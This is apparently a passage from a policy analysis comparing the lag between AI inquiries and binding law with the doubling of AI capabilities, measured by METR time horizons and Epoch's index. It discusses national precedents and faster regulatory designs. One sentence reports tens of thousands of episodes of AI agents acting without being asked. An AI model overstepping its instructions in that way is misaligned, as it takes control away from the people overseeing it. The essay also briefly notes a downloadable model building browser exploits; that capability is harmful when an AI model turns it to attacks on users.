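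None of the proposals was law by early December. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, but they have avoided a long official inquiry. The comment period on a published draft lasted seven weeks, about a quarter of the time the Furman panel needed for its report, and let companies and critics argue over specific legal text.

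Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. An 18-month wait is normal for the platform laws. The draft makes a useful exception for emergencies, when the commerce secretary could order a halt almost immediately. This would give the government a lawful way to stop a dangerous model while officials were still writing the ordinary rules.

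## What the record predicts for AI rules when capabilities grow fast

If an AI inquiry reported in December 2026, the chance of a binding rule on its central proposal within two years would be roughly 10% to 25%. By the end of that period, if the recent trend continued, leading AI models could complete software tasks almost 50 times as long as they can now. Both numbers are rough, but if they are about right, a rule would usually arrive after the technology had moved well beyond what the inquiry studied.

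### Counting doublings

One way to compare lags with AI progress is to count how many times capability doubles between a report and a rule:

n = L / d

Here L is the lag and d is the doubling time, both in months. Over that period capability grows by a factor of 2ⁿ.

The formula needs a measure of capability that can double. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the length of task a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

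GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

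In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow about fivefold (2.3 doublings) in the 16 months Germany took to pass its platform law, and about a thousandfold (10.1 doublings) in the 71 months between the CMA's advertising study and its first conduct requirement.

Progress has since looked faster. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes press coverage of METR's November update, also gives about four months.

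| Lag | Months | Doublings if d = 7 | Doublings if d = 4.3 | Growth in task length if d = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI report to law in force | 6.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 times |
| German report to platform law | 16 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Japanese report to first obligations | 30 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 130 times |
| CMA study to first requirement | 71 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 90,000 times |
| Estimated median for platform inquiries | 85 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 900,000 times |

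### Why long extrapolation fails

The last two rows follow from the formula but aren't believable forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Multiplying that by 90,000 gives more than 500 years of full-time work by one person. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require collaboration. METR has no tasks that would show what even a three-year horizon means.

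The measurements became unreliable long before that. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, only a third longer than the Opus 4.6 figure, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

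The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the number of doublings if it affected old and new models equally. The choice of tasks matters more. METR's January revision cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the number of doublings in a 30-month lag from 5.5 to 7.

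Some doublings of AI time horizons also represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

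Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* offers a second measure. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which doubling a score has no particular meaning. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the trend since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. At that pace, leading models would gain 35 points in Japan's 30 months and 83 in the CMA's 71. The previous record was 169, so 35 points is seven times the latest increase in the record. Comparisons over long periods are difficult because Epoch AI sometimes changes the method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes, and scores from different versions may not be comparable.

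Both measures probably overstate progress on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the index's top two models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted index scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap could come from tasks that were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, since a fairly small share of those can greatly lower an 80% horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between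 June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Impossible tasks explain this less easily, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If that halved the doubling time, Japan's 30 months would contain 14 doublings instead of seven. A doubling count is therefore most useful for lags of up to about two years, and even then it describes well-defined technical tasks better than jobs.

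### What a 2024 report could miss

The bipartisan US House task force on AI reported in December 2024. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A year after that, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, about 14 times as long. Because the Opus 4.6 estimate is uncertain, the true increase could be anywhere from 6 to 80 times, but even a sixfold increase is large for one year.

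Some new AI capabilities differ in kind from earlier ones. In 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, on the Firefox browser. The model studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The task force couldn't have tested anything comparable in 2024. A rule based on the models of that time might have focused on the few companies running the most capable systems and missed an attacker using a downloaded model.

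An inquiry can plan for fast growth in capabilities by recommending duties that depend on what a model can do, or a regulator that can revise its rules. But the longer ministers take to legislate, the more relevant evidence will emerge that the inquiry couldn't have considered.

### The chance of a binding AI rule

The forecast starts from the platform record. Adding the six AI inquiries and policy papers from 2019 to 2025 hardly changes the survival estimate, because only California's led to a binding rule on its central proposal.

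| Time from report | Eleven platform inquiries | With six AI cases added | Forecast for a new AI inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9% | 12% | 10–25% |
| Four years | 19% | 19% | 20–45% |
| Six years | 46% | 42% | 35–65% |

The last column is a judgement. It applies to an inquiry that mainly recommends new duties for AI developers and is conducted for a national government, the EU or a large US state.

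Good reasons exist to forecast a higher rate for AI than the historical one. Legislators in Washington and elsewhere have already drafted frontier AI bills, which could shorten the wait for a bill. A modest law could also, like California's, mostly make existing practice mandatory. AI is more prominent than digital advertising ever was, which makes it harder for ministers to leave a report unanswered for years.

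The main reason for a lower estimate is that the sample is biased towards successful reports, which probably inflates the historical rate. Governments outside the US may also fear trade retaliation for rules that fall mainly on American companies. When AI changes before rules are adopted, ministers have a defensible reason to ask for more study, as India's ministers did with digital platforms.

If an inquiry recommends modest duties and a suitable bill is already before the legislature, as in California, the chance of binding rules within two years could be around half. Without a bill or a minister committed to one, the chance is probably below 10%.

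Even if AI inquiries led to binding rules at the highest rate in the general range, three quarters of them would have no binding rule after two years. AI capabilities would double 5.6 times in that period if they kept growing at their recent pace.

### How good is the comparison?

Competition inquiries deal with slow harms. If Google overcharges advertisers for another year, the loss is spread thinly and goes unnoticed. AI could cause a sudden, visible disaster, and legislatures can pass safety laws quickly after one. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, and Congress passed a new drug safety law the following June. Australia similarly raised its privacy penalties soon after data breaches in 2022.

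But the disaster led the US Congress to pass a drug bill it had been debating in various forms since 1933. A government that has no draft when an accident happens will either take longer to pass a law or write one in a hurry.

Smaller incidents haven't been enough so far to get a frontier AI law through Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. More than two months later, Congress had still not passed a law. Relying on an accident is also a poor way to get a rule meant to prevent one.

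Australia's social media age limit suggests that wealthy opposition slows platform rules less than it seems to. In November 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, about a week after ministers introduced it, and the duty took effect on 10 December 2025. Some of the same companies are targets of Australia's stalled competition regime, but the age limit was popular with parents and both main parties supported it. Even if platform rules are slow because the opponents are rich, AI developers are rich too, so this wouldn't make AI rules any faster.

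Parliament also passed the age limit before anyone knew how well age-checking technology would work, though study usually comes before law. The government published the results of its trial of the technology about nine months later, while platforms were still preparing to comply. Legislating first was a gamble, but the year of preparation gave officials a chance to use the results.

An AI law with an equally simple and popular requirement, such as limits on chatbots for children, could plausibly move as fast. Rules against catastrophic misuse are harder to explain and need more technical work, so they look more like competition policy.

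### The case for studying first

Careful study can prevent bad rules, though a 19-month inquiry didn't keep the loophole out of Australia's 2021 news code. An inquiry can also give a rule legitimacy. California's SB 53 gets some of its authority from the academics' report that preceded it, which may make it harder for a later governor to dismiss the law as one senator's project.

The strongest argument for studying a market first is that detailed evidence helps a regulator defend its decisions in court, as Germany's cartel office did when Amazon challenged its designation. South Africa's competition commission lost over fresh produce because it had used the wrong procedure, which more careful legal work could have avoided. But evidence can go out of date during an AI inquiry, as it did in the US government's case against Facebook. At the recent rate, AI capabilities would double 1.4 times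 in the six months the Furman panel took, and six times in the 26 months of South Africa's first platform inquiry. A short inquiry keeps most of the benefits of study and leaves much less time for the evidence to become outdated.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to worry less about doublings. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption in safety-critical uses lags decades behind invention.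 If they are right, a hospital or a bank may have changed very little after seven capability doublings, and a regulator would have more time than the table suggests.

This argument is convincing for uses of AI that an organisation has to adopt. It is much weaker for misuse, since somebody who wants to attack Firefox doesn't have to retrain staff or get a regulator's approval. AI companies are another exception, because they can adopt their own models immediately. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably reply that when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The evidence from Anthropic is also hard for outsiders to check.

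Kapoor and colleagues' view does not support waiting. They want serious reform of institutions and think society has neglected resilience, its ability to withstand harm when prevention fails. They also accept that slowing change can provide useful time. Legislatures are also slow, so anyone who expects organisational change to take years should want governments to start early. Bommasani also co-wrote the California report, which led to a law within seven months.

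### Designs that shorten the wait

Before a study ends, governments could give the regulator the power to make binding orders based on its findings. This would remove the wait for a bill and much of the delay after enactment. South Africa's orders to Google and Takealot are the best evidence for this approach. A regulator with such powers may still hold back, as the CMA did in 2020, so a legislature could require it either to act within a set time or to publish its reasons for not acting. For AI, a clearly defined emergency power would also avoid a repeat of the improvised controls on Claude Fable.

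Britain has also made rules while an inquiry was still running. After the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, ministers banned combustible cladding on new high-rise homes in England from December 2018. The inquiry did not publish its final report until September 2024. Ministers could act because one important cause was already clear, and they left the harder questions to the inquiry.

Rules triggered by measured capability are attractive because they would apply as soon as a model became dangerous, without another vote. Australia's news charge shows how quickly an automatic threshold can bind companies, but its threshold is revenue, which is much easier to measure than capability. METR's tests stopped giving reliable readings within months of the first model with a 12-hour time horizon. The EU AI Act uses training computation as a proxy. Developers can calculate it in advance, but it doesn't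 directly measure what a model can do. Proxies can miss their targets, as when the DMA's user thresholds failed to capture cloud services.

Anthropic's policy shows how a capability trigger can become disputed. One of its thresholds is met when AI research progresses twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. A legal trigger would need a named official to decide such cases, and probably a presumption that the duty applies during the dispute.

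That official would need access to the evidence. Standing evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute can supply it quickly. METR, for example, needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, while a typical inquiry takes six months or more. But evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation are in a weak position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That commercial reason may be legitimate, but a public evaluator should at least be able to show the regulator the full evidence. Evaluators also can't make rules without legal powers, which the UK's Digital Markets Unit lacked in its early years.

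Interim duties that expire could cover some of the gap. Japan's 2020 transparency act filled a similar gap before the stricter smartphone act, but it had no expiry date. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that let messaging services keep scanning for child abuse material, and in 2024 it extended the law because legislators hadn't agreed on a permanent one. Such a deadline doesn't force agreement, so a sensible interim law for frontier AI might require incident reports and access for evaluators for three years and, if legislators missed that deadline, stay in force until they replaced or repealed it.

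Fixed deadlines for a government response would probably help least. Australia's government answered the ACCC's 2019 report promptly, but few of the proposals it supported in principle became binding. Deadlines work better when they require a legal decision, as with Germany's competition reform and the CMA's designation of Google. A government that wants to study AI first could commit in law to give parliament, within six months of the report, either a bill or a published decision not to legislate.
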